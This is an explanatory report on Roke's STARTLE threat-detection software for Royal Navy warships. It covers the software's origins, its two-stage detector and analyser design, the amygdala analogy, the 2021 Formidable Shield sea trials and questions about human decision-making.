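# Roke's STARTLE threat-detection software for Royal Navy warships

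## What is STARTLE, and how did it come to be used on warships?

STARTLE is threat-detection software from the British defence engineering company Roke. On a warship, it monitors data from the ship's sensors, picks out contacts that behave abnormally or suspiciously, and alerts the sailors and officers who follow those contacts and direct the ship's weapons. A contact is any object the sensors detect, such as an aircraft, a missile or another ship. STARTLE's main government sponsor is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. According to Dstl's *The Science Inside 2021* (2021), STARTLE detects suspicious contacts "continuously and autonomously" and alerts the crew so that they can act early. Engineers call such software decision support, meaning that it informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to act.

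Roke Manor Research, known as Roke, began in 1956 as a research arm of the electronics firm Plessey. It later passed to Siemens, and has belonged to the British defence group Chemring since 2010. Roke works from a manor house near Romsey in Hampshire, mainly on sensors, communications and data analysis for defence and security customers. But Tech Monitor described it as best known for Hawk-Eye, cricket's ball-tracking system.

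Almost everything public about STARTLE's history comes from Roke, Chemring or the Ministry of Defence. The trade press mostly reworked their announcements, so articles that agree are often based on the same press release.

### The workload in the operations room

A warship's crew follows contacts and directs weapons from a compartment called the operations room. On one aircraft carrier, according to the Royal Navy's *Nerve centre of new carrier Prince of Wales ready for action* (2018), the crew there watches for threats, tracks the ship's own jets and helicopters, and directs missions ranging from intercepting hostile aircraft to delivering disaster relief. Looking for danger is therefore one job among several, and much of it falls to ratings, the sailors below officer rank. The Royal Navy's *Warfare Specialist*, a recruitment page for one such job, says a mistake could leave the ship damaged.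 The principal warfare officer ranks above them and runs the fight from the operations room on the captain's behalf. The Royal Navy's *Warfare Officer* places that post on the career ladder between officer of the watch and executive officer, the ship's second in command.

The crew watch for airborne threats on the air picture, a continuously updated display of everything detected in the air around the ship. Most of what it shows is harmless, such as airliners and friendly helicopters and fighters, but a hostile aircraft may look much like any of these until it turns or descends. Somebody has to notice the change, check it against other sensors and report it quickly. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a crew that first detects one at 30 kilometres has less than two minutes to recognise it and respond.

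Operators' attention also declines over a long watch. When Roke announced a 2021 demonstration of STARTLE, it named less operator fatigue from "cognitive burden" as a key benefit. The aim is plausible, but Roke gave no figures for it, such as the number of contacts missed without the software or operators' workload scores with it.

A warship's crew tries to maintain situational awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, what it is doing and what it may do next. Roke calls its product "machine situational awareness". The software is meant to keep its own running assessment and draw the operator's attention to the contacts that deserve it. According to Naval Technology, it is intended to help the principal warfare officer by processing several sources of information and cueing other systems to assess and confirm possible threats. Cueing means directing a sensor or a processing program to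 examine more closely something already flagged.

Ranking threats and matching each to a missile, gun or decoy is a separate task from STARTLE's, known as threat evaluation and weapon assignment. In the Royal Navy's trials, a different program, SYCOIEA from the IT company CGI, supported that work. STARTLE also does not replace the combat management system, the software that joins a ship's sensors, displays and weapons. *Our response to the Royal Navy's Digitisation Programme* (Cotton, 2019), a set of slides from the warship builder BAE Systems, lists radar, sonar, gun fire control, Sea Ceptor missiles, Sting Ray torpedoes and decoys among the parts of a combat system. STARTLE has to connect to these systems before it can help a crew, and this requirement shaped its later history.

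### A threat monitor for driverless vehicles

Roke did not first present STARTLE as a naval product. Ducat (2021), in *Roke wins prestigious E&T Innovation Award for its STARTLE® AI system*, dates the idea to 2007. Ducat was Roke's chief marketing officer, writing to celebrate the award, and did not detail what the company had developed by that year.

Roke announced STARTLE on 12 July 2012 as a threat monitor for autonomous vehicles. Roke (2012) called it the world's first such system to emulate a mammal's conditioned fear response, in which an animal learns to treat a once neutral signal as a warning of danger. It combined an artificial neural network with diagnostic expert systems, programs that use specialists' knowledge to interpret a set of symptoms. The company promised earlier warnings for both the vehicle and its remote supervisor.

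The reasoning behind the vehicle version applies almost unchanged to ships. A remote operator needs to concentrate on the mission rather than watch constantly for threats. Mike Hook, then principal consultant at Roke, argued that by the time the operator turned to a threat, it could be too late to save the vehicle. The vehicle should therefore watch for threats itself, using little computing power until something seems dangerous. In *Boo! Teaching robots to be scared*, written for the broadcaster GMA News, Panela gave an example. STARTLE detects something like a pothole in the sensor data and warns the vehicle's control system, which then devotes more computing power to analysing and avoiding it. Panela reported that Roke had also tried the software on robot health monitoring, where it could learn to react to sudden changes in battery power or temperature.

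Efficiency was one of STARTLE's selling points. Paul Webb, who managed Roke's unmanned systems business, said in The Engineer's *Device helps autonomous vehicles avoid danger* that autonomous vehicles carry several sensors but don't need all of them running all the time, so software that decides which to use and when saves electricity. He also thought STARTLE could work in crewed systems or in unrelated fields.

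The evidence at this stage was thin. The Engineer reported tests in ground vehicle simulations. Hook told the magazine that checking each suspicion before raising an alarm "drops the false alarm rate", but neither the original rate nor the improved one was published. Simulations can show that a mechanism works as designed, but they are much weaker evidence of how it copes with dirty sensors and events that nobody thought to simulate.

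### Perception, the network security version

One of the unrelated fields was computer security. Panela had already reported in 2012 that Roke had tested STARTLE on computer networks. Tech Monitor later wrote that it had served as a neural network for spotting penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a real network to find its weak points. As in the operations room, the task is to find the few items that matter in a great deal of ordinary traffic.

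Roke describes the commercial product, Perception, as "a previous version of STARTLE". It says that a range of organisations tried Perception in 2016 and that the outsourcing company Serco deployed it worldwide, and Ducat repeats this account. Older announcements from the Chemring group match it only loosely. Chemring (2014) launched Perception on 29 April 2014, two years before the trials that Roke mentions, and described it in the same terms, as a neural network architecture that mimics the fear response of mammals. By June 2016 the product had reached version 2.0, and Chemring Technology Solutions (2016), the arm of the group that sold it, was offering a free update to existing customers and a free 30-day trial to new ones.

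Chemring Technology Solutions' *Serco Invests in Cyber Security Technology for Global Network* (2016) traces Perception to 2011 and to work for the UK government. The company's *Frost & Sullivan Recognises Perception as Most Innovative New Cyber Security Software* (2018) identifies the customer as the Ministry of Defence. If the dates are right, Perception came four years after Roke conceived the idea and a year before Roke announced STARTLE for vehicles. "Previous version" then seems a loose description, as the two look more like products of one idea that Chemring companies developed for different buyers.

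Serco's use of Perception is the best documented. In July 2016 the company announced that it would install the software across its operations in the UK, the USA, the Middle East and Australia. Mark Henshaw, its head of information security, said Perception had found malware, policy breaches, suspicious data movements and badly configured devices, many of which Serco's existing systems had missed. No customer publicly described findings like these for the vehicle version. However, Henshaw's account is a testimonial in the seller's own press release, Serco had helped with the beta tests, and he gave no count of threats found or of false alarms. Good results on an office network would also be weak evidence about missile detection, which allows far less time. A network analyst can look into an alert over an afternoon, and Chemring advertised Perception's ability to link events months apart.

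### The 2016 contract and the move to naval use

In *Bio inspired data monitoring and alerting systems*, Roke writes that it was given the task of building a system for threat monitoring "in a maritime environment", and that STARTLE was its answer. The page doesn't give a date or name the customer. Roke was promoting STARTLE for vehicles in 2012, so the passage probably describes the later work for Dstl rather than the original invention.

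Roke (2016) announced on 17 October 2016 that Dstl had awarded it a third phase of that work, but did not say when the first two took place. Hook, by now STARTLE's lead software architect, said the earlier phases had shown that Roke could "successfully apply these techniques to real data" taken from complicated situations. This was a step beyond the vehicle simulations, since real data contain noise and gaps that simulated data tend to lack. But the claim is modest. Hook did not say where the data came from, how many threats they contained or how many of those STARTLE found, and "successfully apply" could describe anything from a program that ran without failing to one that outperformed a trained operator.

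In the third phase, Roke was to integrate STARTLE into the Open Architecture Combat System (OACS), a Dstl demonstrator on which researchers could show whether an idea was useful in a representative combat system. UKAuthority reported that the contract allowed Roke to call itself the first supplier to integrate artificial intelligence into OACS. The announcement promised only a demonstration. According to press coverage, STARTLE would help a principal warfare officer if the Navy eventually integrated it into the sensor suites of its warships.

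An open architecture has published connections into which another company's program can fit, whereas adding one to a closed combat system means going back to the original supplier for custom work. According to Cotton's slides, the Royal Navy hoped an open system would let it add new functions flexibly, faster and at lower cost. For a firm of Roke's size, which builds neither warships nor combat management systems, an open system was the practical way to get its software aboard. Eight years after the contract, Dstl's *Putting the Integration into Multi Domain Integration of Systems* (2024) still showed OACS among the agency's modular open architecture efforts.

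Reports disagree about the money. All of them mention £1 million, but they attach it to different things:

| Outlet | What the £1 million covered |
| --- | --- |
| Naval Technology | The third phase |
| UKAuthority, Tech Monitor, Maritime Journal | An investment of which this was the third phase |
| ITPro | The whole project |
| Professional Engineering | A contract "of a £1 million investment" |

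The £1 million reported for STARTLE was probably the total for all three phases, though neither Dstl nor Roke has confirmed this in the documents that describe the contract. Roke's own release gives no sum. UKAuthority, Tech Monitor and Maritime Journal all wrote of a third phase of a £1 million investment in nearly identical words, which suggests that they copied from one announcement. That phrase most naturally means that £1 million was the total, and ITPro's *AI will help Royal Navy warships detect combat threats* took it that way. Naval Technology's "third phase investment of £1m" looks like a shortened version of the same phrase, and Professional Engineering's *Dstl funds artificial intelligence for future Royal Navy operations* could mean either.

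Whichever reading is right, the figure is not the full cost of STARTLE. Ducat lists four sources of funds: Roke itself, its parent the Chemring Group, Dstl and the Royal Navy. Ducat does not say how much each contributed, so the share paid with public money is unknown.

The open route eventually got STARTLE onto ships. Janes reported that Dstl brought it aboard the frigate HMS Lancaster and the destroyer HMS Dragon for a NATO exercise off Scotland in May 2021, through an open combat management system from BAE Systems. Roke still described this as a trial, whose lessons would support "the development of a deployable capability".

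## How does STARTLE detect threats, and what does it take from animal fear?

As Roke describes it, the STARTLE software that went aboard HMS Lancaster and HMS Dragon works in two stages. A detector runs continuously and flags contacts that look abnormal. Each flag starts a second program, the threat analyser, which gathers more evidence and assesses whether the danger is real. If the danger seems real, the software sends the operator an alert that includes the reasons for it.

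Most of the detail comes from what Roke and Hook told the press about the vehicle version in 2012, and from an undated feature list on Roke's website. Neither source confirms that the naval version still contains the parts Roke named in 2012.

### The detector

In 2012 Roke did not explain how the neural network and the expert systems divided the work. Panela wrote that the network looks for inconsistent or abnormal data, so it does the detection and the expert systems presumably do the analysis.

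An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. On a ship, the inputs might be a contact's height, speed, heading and distance, and the final output a score for how abnormal the contact looks. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the scores come out as the engineers want. After that, each new score takes only a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the ship's computers can run the network constantly on every contact.

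It is less clear what the network looks for. Hook told The Engineer that it looks at "possible threats that it has been trained to detect", while Panela described a search for anything abnormal. A network trained on known threats should recognise a familiar attack but may miss a new weapon. One trained on normal traffic can flag a new kind of attack, but it will also flag an airliner diverting around a thunderstorm. Roke's phrase "anomalous or threatening conditions" covers both approaches, and STARTLE may well combine them.

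Detecting abnormal behaviour requires a good model of what is normal. UDRC's *E_WP4*, a page on British defence research into anomaly detection, is based on the premise that finding more complex anomalies requires better models of normality. This is difficult at sea because normal conditions change as a warship moves, and it may go from a quiet stretch of ocean to a crowded strait in a few days. Roke says on its website that "fast machine learning" allows quick adaptation, but doesn't say how many examples this needs, how long it takes, or whether a crew could do it on board.

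### The analyser and "goal proving"

The specialists' knowledge in an expert system usually takes the form of if-then rules. A simple rule might be "If an aircraft is approaching the ship, losing height and not identifying itself, then treat it as a possible attacker." Getting such rules from experienced officers and writing them down is slow. But rules need no training examples, which is an advantage because missile attacks on warships are rare.

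Roke's website lists a "goal proving subsystem" that "embeds human expertise" among STARTLE's features, but doesn't define the term. It most likely refers to backward chaining, a standard method in expert systems. A program using this method starts with a goal, which is a conclusion to test, such as "this aircraft is attacking the ship". It finds the rules that would establish that conclusion and checks their conditions one by one. Any condition it can't check directly becomes a smaller goal with its own rules. The process ends when the evidence establishes the first goal or the program runs out of rules to try.

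Hook's remark to The Engineer that STARTLE "will seek to prove whether there is a threat or not" fits this reading, but he was describing the vehicle version, and Roke has not confirmed the link. "Goal" could also mean the contact's own aim, in which case the subsystem would test guesses about what a pilot is trying to do.

Backward chaining would also explain the cueing, since each unchecked condition shows what evidence is missing. According to Roke, STARTLE automatically seeks more data from "a particular sensor, data store or processing algorithm", so cueing can include looking up stored records. Tech Monitor added that the software can use "intercept-derived data", presumably information from intercepted signals, held in local or cloud storage. In The Business Magazine's *Romsey*, Hook said part of what made the software clever was the way it "redistributes resources" to decide whether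 threats are real.

In 2016, Chemring Technology Solutions marketed Perception, the network security product, as having no rigid "rules-based" architecture, although expert systems normally consist of rules. Perception may have dropped them, but the company more probably meant that it did not rely on a fixed list of known attacks, because the same announcement describes "complex logic" that analyses suspicious activity in depth. Either way, it is uncertain how much of the 2012 design the naval software inherited.

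Hook's claim that the second stage cuts false alarms is sound in principle, but that stage can also reject real threats. As an invented example, suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless readings, or 100, and the analyser wrongly confirms 5% of those. The operator then gets five false alarms instead of 100. If the detector also flags 98% of real threats and the analyser confirms 95% of those, together they catch about 93% (0.98 × 0.95), compared with 98% for the detector alone. Engineers can catch more threats by lowering the threshold, the score at which the detector raises a flag, but the analyser then has more false leads to check.

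### A constructed example

Roke has not published a step-by-step example of how STARTLE detects a threat. The example below is made up, including its numbers and rules, and assumes that goal proving means backward chaining.

An aircraft is flying at 9,000 metres along an air lane, a corridor for civil traffic, 72 kilometres from a frigate. It turns out of the lane towards the ship and starts to descend at 30 metres a second while covering 240 metres a second over the sea. At those rates it will reach the ship, at sea level, in five minutes. The air picture shows little at first, because ten seconds after the turn the aircraft has moved only 2.4 kilometres and descended 300 metres.

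Before the turn, the detector scores this contact at 0.1 because its height, speed and heading resemble those of the airliners in the training data. The turn and steep descent raise the score to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.6, so the detector flags the contact. The flag means only that the behaviour is unusual. An airliner that has lost cabin pressure also descends steeply, to reach breathable air.

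To prove that the aircraft is attacking, the analyser must now confirm four conditions. The aircraft's path must lead to the ship, and a path-prediction algorithm puts the closest approach at under a kilometre. No flight plan may account for the turn, and the analyser finds no match in a store of plans. The aircraft must not identify itself as civil, and its transponder, the radio device that reports identity and height, stopped replying at the turn. Last, the aircraft must carry a military radar, so the analyser cues a receiver that picks up other craft's radar signals, and the receiver detects one typical of a strike aircraft.

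Twenty seconds after the turn, the operator gets an alert that lists these four findings. The operator then has four minutes and 40 seconds to check them against the air picture, report the contact and respond. If the transponder had been sending the standard emergency code, and the store had listed a matching airliner, the proof would have failed and the operator might never have seen an alert.

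### Conditioned fear and the amygdala

In a typical fear-conditioning experiment, an animal hears a tone and then receives an electric shock. *A neurocomputational amygdala model of auditory fear conditioning* explains that after only a few repetitions, the animal reacts defensively to the tone alone. The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in the brain's temporal lobe, is central to this learning. Panela reported that Hook and his colleagues modelled STARTLE on the amygdala.

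The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux hypothesized that sound reaches the amygdala by two routes. The short route comes directly from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. The long route passes through the auditory cortex, which probably adds finer detail about pitch and pattern. In the popular version, as given by Politecnico di Torino, a "low road" produces rapid defensive action from raw data and a "high road" brings in experience and reasoning.

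STARTLE's quick detector and slower analyser resemble LeDoux's two routes, but they are connected differently. LeDoux's routes work in parallel, so the cortex processes the sound whether or not the short route has raised an alarm, and an animal can still pick up a danger on the long route that it missed on the short one. STARTLE's stages, as Roke describes them, work in series. The analyser waits for the detector's flag, so it would not catch a threat the detector missed unless Roke has added a backup it doesn't mention. The short route also triggers action, such as freezing, whereas the detector only triggers an investigation.

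Neuroscientists have since complicated the two-road account. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues noted that an early computer model of the two roads had several shortcomings as a complete model of fear circuitry and could not handle the timing between stimuli. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018) found maladaptive passive fear both in people with damage to one part of the amygdala and in rats in which they had silenced the same part. That part normally helps an animal switch from freezing to escaping when escape is possible, so the amygdala does more than detect threats.

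According to Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, LeDoux argues that fear is a conscious state that scientists cannot study in animals, and that they should study "defensive survival circuits" instead. His argument doesn't disprove the short route, but it makes "fear response" an imprecise term for what animals do, and even less precise for what a program does.

### The startle reflex is something else

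The product's name suggests the startle reflex, which animals do not have to learn. *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation* (2011) describes it as a fast muscular flinch at a sudden, intense sound, touch or jolt. The signal passes through only a few nerve cells between the ear and the muscles. A rat flinches when a sound rises 80 to 90 decibels above its hearing threshold within about 15 milliseconds. A naval equivalent would be a fixed alarm that sounds whenever anything approaches faster than a certain speed.

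The same study shows how the reflex and learned fear are connected. The researchers played a quieter sound to seven captive grey seals, followed two seconds later by a startling pulse of noise. The five seals that flinched at the pulse also learned to fear the quieter sound. From the sixth session it reliably made them flee, even though it could not startle them by itself. STARTLE's detector resembles this learned reaction because training gives a harmless-looking signal its meaning.

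From about the same session, the seals' fear also spread to the place itself, and they began to avoid it even when the researchers played no sound. On a warship, learning that spread in this way would produce false alarms, and STARTLE would need its analyser to filter them out.

### How much of the comparison is real

STARTLE monitors constantly using little computation and runs more demanding analysis only when needed. This design choice goes back to the vehicle version, but it hardly needs a brain as its model. Engineers call the arrangement a cascade. Digital cameras have used it to find faces, running a quick test across the whole picture and slower tests only where the quick one succeeds.

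STARTLE also learns from examples, but this works differently from conditioning in animals. An animal needs only a few trials, and pain marks the signal as dangerous. A warship can't learn about missiles by being hit, so people have to collect and label examples, and neural networks usually need a great many. ITPro wrote that STARTLE learns from threats it has previously encountered, which suggests it keeps learning while in use. Hook's phrase "has been trained to detect" suggests it was trained beforehand, and Roke has not clarified this.

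The amygdala seems to be only an analogy, as Roke has identified no component that reproduces its structure. In 2012, the year Roke announced STARTLE, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues published a model that imitates the amygdala more closely. Sound enters through 24 units, one for each frequency band. Modules of ten units represent parts of the thalamus, cortex and amygdala, and a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. The paper gives the equations and most of the settings, so another laboratory could rebuild the network and test whether it learns a fear response to a tone.

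Researchers can also test whether a fear-like mechanism helps. Government Technology's *Do robots experience fear?* reports on a team that compared a robot control system with a fear response to systems without one, using simulated obstacles. The fear response made the robot better at assessing risks and avoiding danger. Roke could similarly compare STARTLE with a conventional alarm on the same recorded sensor data, but it has published no such result.

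### Explaining an alert

Roke calls STARTLE an "eXplainable (X) AI architecture" and says that an operator can validate its reasoning. This is believable for the analyser, because an expert system can record each rule it applied and each fact that satisfied the rule. The four findings in the constructed example are a record of that kind. Chemring Technology Solutions said that Perception's alerts similarly showed what had happened and why the analyst should investigate.

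The detector is harder to explain because its score comes from a large number of weights that a sailor can't interpret. Engineers can estimate which inputs raised a score, but only approximately, and Roke has not said whether STARTLE uses any method for doing this. This often won't matter, because if the analyser has established from separate evidence that an aircraft is dangerous, the operator can judge that evidence without knowing why the detector flagged the aircraft.

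Missed threats are a bigger problem. If the detector never flags a contact, the analyser may never examine it, so no rule runs and there is nothing to explain. The operator cannot tell from the lack of an alert whether the sky is safe or the detector has failed. Roke describes STARTLE as "an independent source of information", which implies that the crew still watch the air picture themselves and could catch what the software misses. They are less likely to do so if they come to rely on the alerts. Roke also does not mention whether operators can review contacts that the analyser examined and dismissed.

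In its maritime case study, Roke says explainability is meant to help operators "gain confidence in the recommendations", but that confidence is useful only when the recommendations are right. A better test would measure whether operators who see the reasons reject more false alarms without also dismissing real threats. Roke has published no such measurement.

### Undisclosed details

Roke appears to have published no technical paper or patent on STARTLE, either under its own name or Hook's. Roke said in 2012 that it held more than 430 patents, so one could cover STARTLE under a more generic title.

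The public descriptions leave out the neural network's type and size, its training data, the number and content of the expert rules, and the thresholds. They also give no rates for missed threats or false alarms, and no processing time more exact than Hook's "blink of an eye". Roke has good reason to keep some of this secret. An attacker who knew the thresholds could plan an approach that stays just below them, and one who knew the training data could look for tactics missing from it. Publishing overall error rates from a past trial would reveal much less. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the two-stage design works better than a simpler alarm.

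## What have the trials at sea shown?

The trials have shown that STARTLE can run on working warships, and at least one sailor who used it thought it made him faster. Dstl may know much more, because it collected data during the main trial in 2021. But neither Dstl nor the Royal Navy appears to have published any measurement of how well the software detected threats.

### Formidable Shield 2021

HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster carried STARTLE during Exercise Formidable Shield, which ran from 15 May to 3 June 2021 at the Ministry of Defence's Hebrides Range off north-west Scotland. Allied navies use the exercise to practise joint air and missile defence with live weapons. According to the UK government press release *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* (29 May 2021), ten nations sent more than 15 ships, 10 aircraft and around 3,300 military personnel. A NATO naval headquarters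 led the exercise on behalf of the US Sixth Fleet.

The targets ranged from ballistic missiles to sea-skimming weapons flying at twice the speed of sound, according to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021). A sea-skimming missile stays hidden from a ship's radar until it comes over the horizon, which is roughly 30 kilometres away for a radar high on a mast. At twice the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 44 seconds. Saving five seconds would free more than a tenth of the time the crew has to respond.

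Dstl's scientists led the experiment. Roke provided STARTLE and planned to put staff on both ships. CGI provided SYCOIEA, the weapon-advice program. BAE Systems provided the shared infrastructure and the open combat management system that connected both programs to the ships. Dstl's military adviser, Lieutenant Commander Terri Thompson, was to sail on the frigate and link the engineers and scientists with the crew who would operate the ship in combat.

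Shared infrastructure is a common set of computers and displays, so a new program doesn't need its own hardware. The Navy had begun fitting it a few years earlier. In *DSEI 2017 naval technology zone*, a speech he gave as head of the Royal Navy, Jones (2017) announced that the frigate HMS Westminster would go to sea with it later that year and that, if it worked, the other Type 23 frigates would get it by 2020. Lancaster is a Type 23, so this plan probably explains how the ship could take STARTLE in 2021.

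Dstl and the three companies also had to make the new programs work alongside the ships' existing radars and combat management systems. It isn't public whether STARTLE's alerts appeared on the operators' usual displays or on a separate screen. A separate screen would add to the operators' work, which Roke promotes the software as a way to reduce.

Scott reported for Janes, in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, that the exercise let Dstl evaluate the performance and benefit of AI in a representative operational environment. Dstl also wanted live data to refine the programs. The data may have been more valuable than the evaluation, since engineers have few real missile attacks to train or test on. But in Roke's announcement, Thompson spoke of going aboard to "showcase" STARTLE and its benefits, which is an odd task for someone from Dstl, the agency evaluating it.

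### What the crew reported

The published results are accounts from crew members. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who worked in Lancaster's operations room, told the Royal Navy that he could identify missile threats "more quickly than usual" and even "outwit the operations room". Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, the ship's weapon engineer officer, said it was "truly impressive" to watch STARTLE and SYCOIEA help the crew in real time against a live supersonic missile.

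Brooks's statement carries some weight because he was a trained operator rather than a salesman, and he knew how fast he normally worked. If he was right, the software ran in real time on a ship at sea and gave him information he could use under pressure, which laboratory tests cannot establish. Alasdair Gilchrist, Dstl's programme manager, drew the same distinction when he said his team could prove the AI in the laboratory but that getting it into sailors' hands was the achievement.

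But "more quickly" could mean one second or twenty, and Brooks was in no position to count the threats that STARTLE missed across two ships and three weeks. He also knew that missiles were coming, so he was probably more alert than a sailor five hours into a quiet patrol. The improvement may not have come from STARTLE, because the Navy tested it together with SYCOIEA. The Navy quoted Brooks straight after claiming that SYCOIEA helps a crew identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator. This was also a press release, so the Navy was unlikely to quote a sailor who found the alerts distracting.

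Brooks's remarks should also be treated with caution because the Navy published them on 29 May, five days before the exercise ended and presumably before anyone had analysed the data. On the same day the UK government stated as fact that the AI "improves the early detection of lethal threat", but at that point this could only have been an early impression or a description of what the designers intended.

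The remark about outwitting the operations room probably means that Brooks identified a threat before colleagues using the ordinary displays. If so, the trial on Lancaster was close to a side-by-side comparison, and Dstl may have the timings.

### Was this the first use of AI at sea?

In its headline, the government called the trial the first use of AI at sea. Forces News repeated the claim in *Navy Uses Artificial Intelligence At Sea For First Time*, adding "for the first time ever". The Navy's article opens with the same claim, but further down Leveridge acknowledges earlier experiments with AI and says this was the first against live missiles.

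Leveridge's version is much more credible, partly because Roke mentioned an earlier trial when it announced its plans for Formidable Shield. It wrote that STARTLE had been part of a "successful sea trial" with the Royal Navy, detecting threats in the air and on the surface. Ducat repeated this in December 2021. Neither Roke nor Ducat gave the trial's date, ship or results.

The most likely candidate for a sea trial of STARTLE is Information Warrior, an exercise the Navy held in spring 2017. In October 2016, while Roke was connecting STARTLE to Dstl's combat system demonstrator, Hook said in The Register's *AI, AI, captain* (2016) that the work would provide new data for trials. The same article reported that the Navy hoped to show its AI technologies at Information Warrior. According to the UK government's *Information*, Dstl confirmed in February 2017 that it would use the demonstrator to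 deploy STARTLE there, and said the software would help operators pick out potential threats among air movements in seconds. In late March, days before the exercise began, The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Plans First-Ever "Cyber War Games"* (2017) said STARTLE was expected to debut off Scotland.

All of this describes plans. The exercise took place alongside a multinational one off western Scotland, but the Royal Navy's *Commandos go Digital as they embrace Hi-Tech for the battlefield* (2017) lists AI among its subjects without mentioning STARTLE. Jones didn't mention it either when he reviewed the exercise that September, though he described a three-day event at which AI specialists worked on more than a terabyte of data, including radar and sonar records. Much of Information Warrior happened on land, including a digital headquarters that Royal Marines ran from a barracks in Plymouth,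 so any use of STARTLE in the exercise might not have been a sea trial.

The accounts also differ slightly, as Dstl mentioned only air movements in 2017, whereas Roke's earlier trial covered surface threats as well. Roke may have meant a later trial, perhaps on one of the frigates that received the shared infrastructure after 2017. No ship's name has come to light for either trial. If the trial was at Information Warrior, STARTLE went to sea four years before what was described as the first use of AI at sea.

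### The missing measurements

An outsider would need four measurements to judge STARTLE, and the Formidable Shield exercise was well suited to collecting only some of them.

| Measurement | What it means | Difficulty at a missile range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Share of real threats that lead to an alert | Navies fire few live missiles |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless contacts that lead to an alert | Civil aircraft stay away from live firing |
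| Time saved | Seconds between the software's alert and the crew's own recognition | The crew expect an attack |
| Comparison with unaided crews | Whether a crew performs better with the software than without it | A second crew must face the same attack |

The small number of missiles seriously limits what the trials can show. For example, software that detects only 74% of missiles would still detect ten out of ten about once in 20 tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Navy has not published how many missiles STARTLE faced.

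A third ship, HMS Argyll, took part in the exercise without STARTLE and, as another Type 23 frigate, could have served as a comparison for Lancaster. But Argyll's crew was testing upgraded software and new tactics for the ship's own radar and Sea Ceptor missiles, so any difference between the two crews' reaction times could have had several causes. A better method would be to replay the recorded sensor data ashore to many crews, half with STARTLE and half without. Dstl gathered live data that might make this possible, and a replay could add civil traffic from busier waters.

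### Why the false alarm rate matters

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts, because nearly everything around a warship is harmless. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a ship tracks 500 contacts during a watch and one is a real threat. After both of its stages, STARTLE detects 95% of threats and wrongly raises an alert on 2% of harmless contacts. On average, the 499 harmless contacts produce about ten false alerts (499 × 0.02 = 9.98) and the threat produces 0.95 true alerts, so an alert has about a 9% chance of being real (0.95 ÷ 10.93). On a watch with no threat, which is the usual case, the operator still gets about ten false alerts.

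The harm from false alerts depends partly on their timing. A crew could easily handle ten alerts spread over a four-hour watch, or one every 24 minutes. If all ten came at once and each took 20 seconds to dismiss, the operator would need more than three minutes to clear them, and a supersonic sea-skimming missile could arrive in less than 50 seconds. False alerts can also reduce trust over time, so a sailor who has dismissed 50 in a week may be slow to act on the next alert.

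The same software would look much better on a missile range. With 20 contacts, one of them a missile, it would produce an average of 0.38 false alerts (19 × 0.02), and about 71% of its alerts would be real. Brooks could therefore have had an excellent experience with software that would give him too many false alerts in the English Channel. To reduce false alerts to one for each true one among 500 contacts, Roke would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in the example.

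### Is STARTLE in service?

Roke made bolder claims after the exercise. Ducat wrote in December 2021 that the company had developed the system "from concept all the way through to operation", and Roke's managing director, Paul MacGregor, spoke of "operational deployment". Yet the same article describes the work at Formidable Shield as "on-board demonstrations". For software to be in service, the Navy would normally have to buy it, train crews to use it and keep it up to date after the company's engineers leave. Neither the Navy nor Roke appears to have announced any of this for STARTLE.

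The most recent public statement comes from Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. It included STARTLE in a list of 26 military AI programmes published with *Killing By Code*. In the list's May 2026 update, the entry for STARTLE reads "Tested in exercises in 2024 – unclear if currently operational". By contrast, the group thinks SYCOIEA is probably in use on some Type 45 destroyers.

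The entry gives no source for the 2024 tests, and no announcement of them from the Navy, Dstl or Roke has turned up. They probably weren't part of Formidable Shield, which is held every two years and took place in 2023. HMS Defender destroyed a jet drone with her Sea Viper missiles during that exercise, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Defender destroys drone in exercise which paves the way for future* (2023). The Navy may have tested STARTLE in a smaller exercise without publicity, or the 2024 date may be a mistake. The list's description of STARTLE is copied almost word for word from the government's 2021 press release, so the group may have had little other information.

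Under a large 2025 contract for a programme called RECODE, BAE Systems will maintain and modernise the Navy's combat management systems and shared infrastructure for eight years, with an option for two more. *Hundreds of UK jobs sustained with £285m combat management systems contract*, an announcement from the Ministry of Defence's procurement arm, DE&S, doesn't mention STARTLE. This is only weak evidence that the Navy has dropped the software, because the announcement doesn't name any other company's program either, and it promises investment in smaller suppliers.

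In the announcement, DE&S lists situation awareness and threat evaluation among the tools that the combat management systems already provide, so the Navy would need evidence that STARTLE adds something to them. If it finds that evidence, installation should be fairly easy, because RECODE covers the Type 23 frigates and Type 45 destroyers, the two classes that carried STARTLE in 2021, and the shared infrastructure that connected it to the ships.

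## Does STARTLE leave the decision to people, and what do critics say?

Roke and the Royal Navy say STARTLE gives advice and leaves decisions to the crew. Critics of military AI doubt that people still make such decisions in practice when they have only seconds to act and a program has already produced an answer.

### What STARTLE controls

In 2021 the UK government said STARTLE eases sailors' load with "live recommendations and alerts". Scott called STARTLE and the weapon-advice program SYCOIEA "tactical decision aids".

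A recommendation goes further than an alert because it proposes what to do about a contact as well as drawing the operator's attention to it. No example of a STARTLE recommendation appears to be public. Such a recommendation could be as mild as "check this contact's identity" or as strong as "treat this contact as hostile", which would settle much of what a crew must decide before firing.

Roke's product page *What is STARTLE®?* advertises reasoning that operators can validate, as well as software that "characterises threats autonomously" and automatically directs "sensors and assets". Ducat makes similar claims. These statements are compatible because STARTLE can classify a contact and point a sensor at it without human approval, and still leave the response to the crew.

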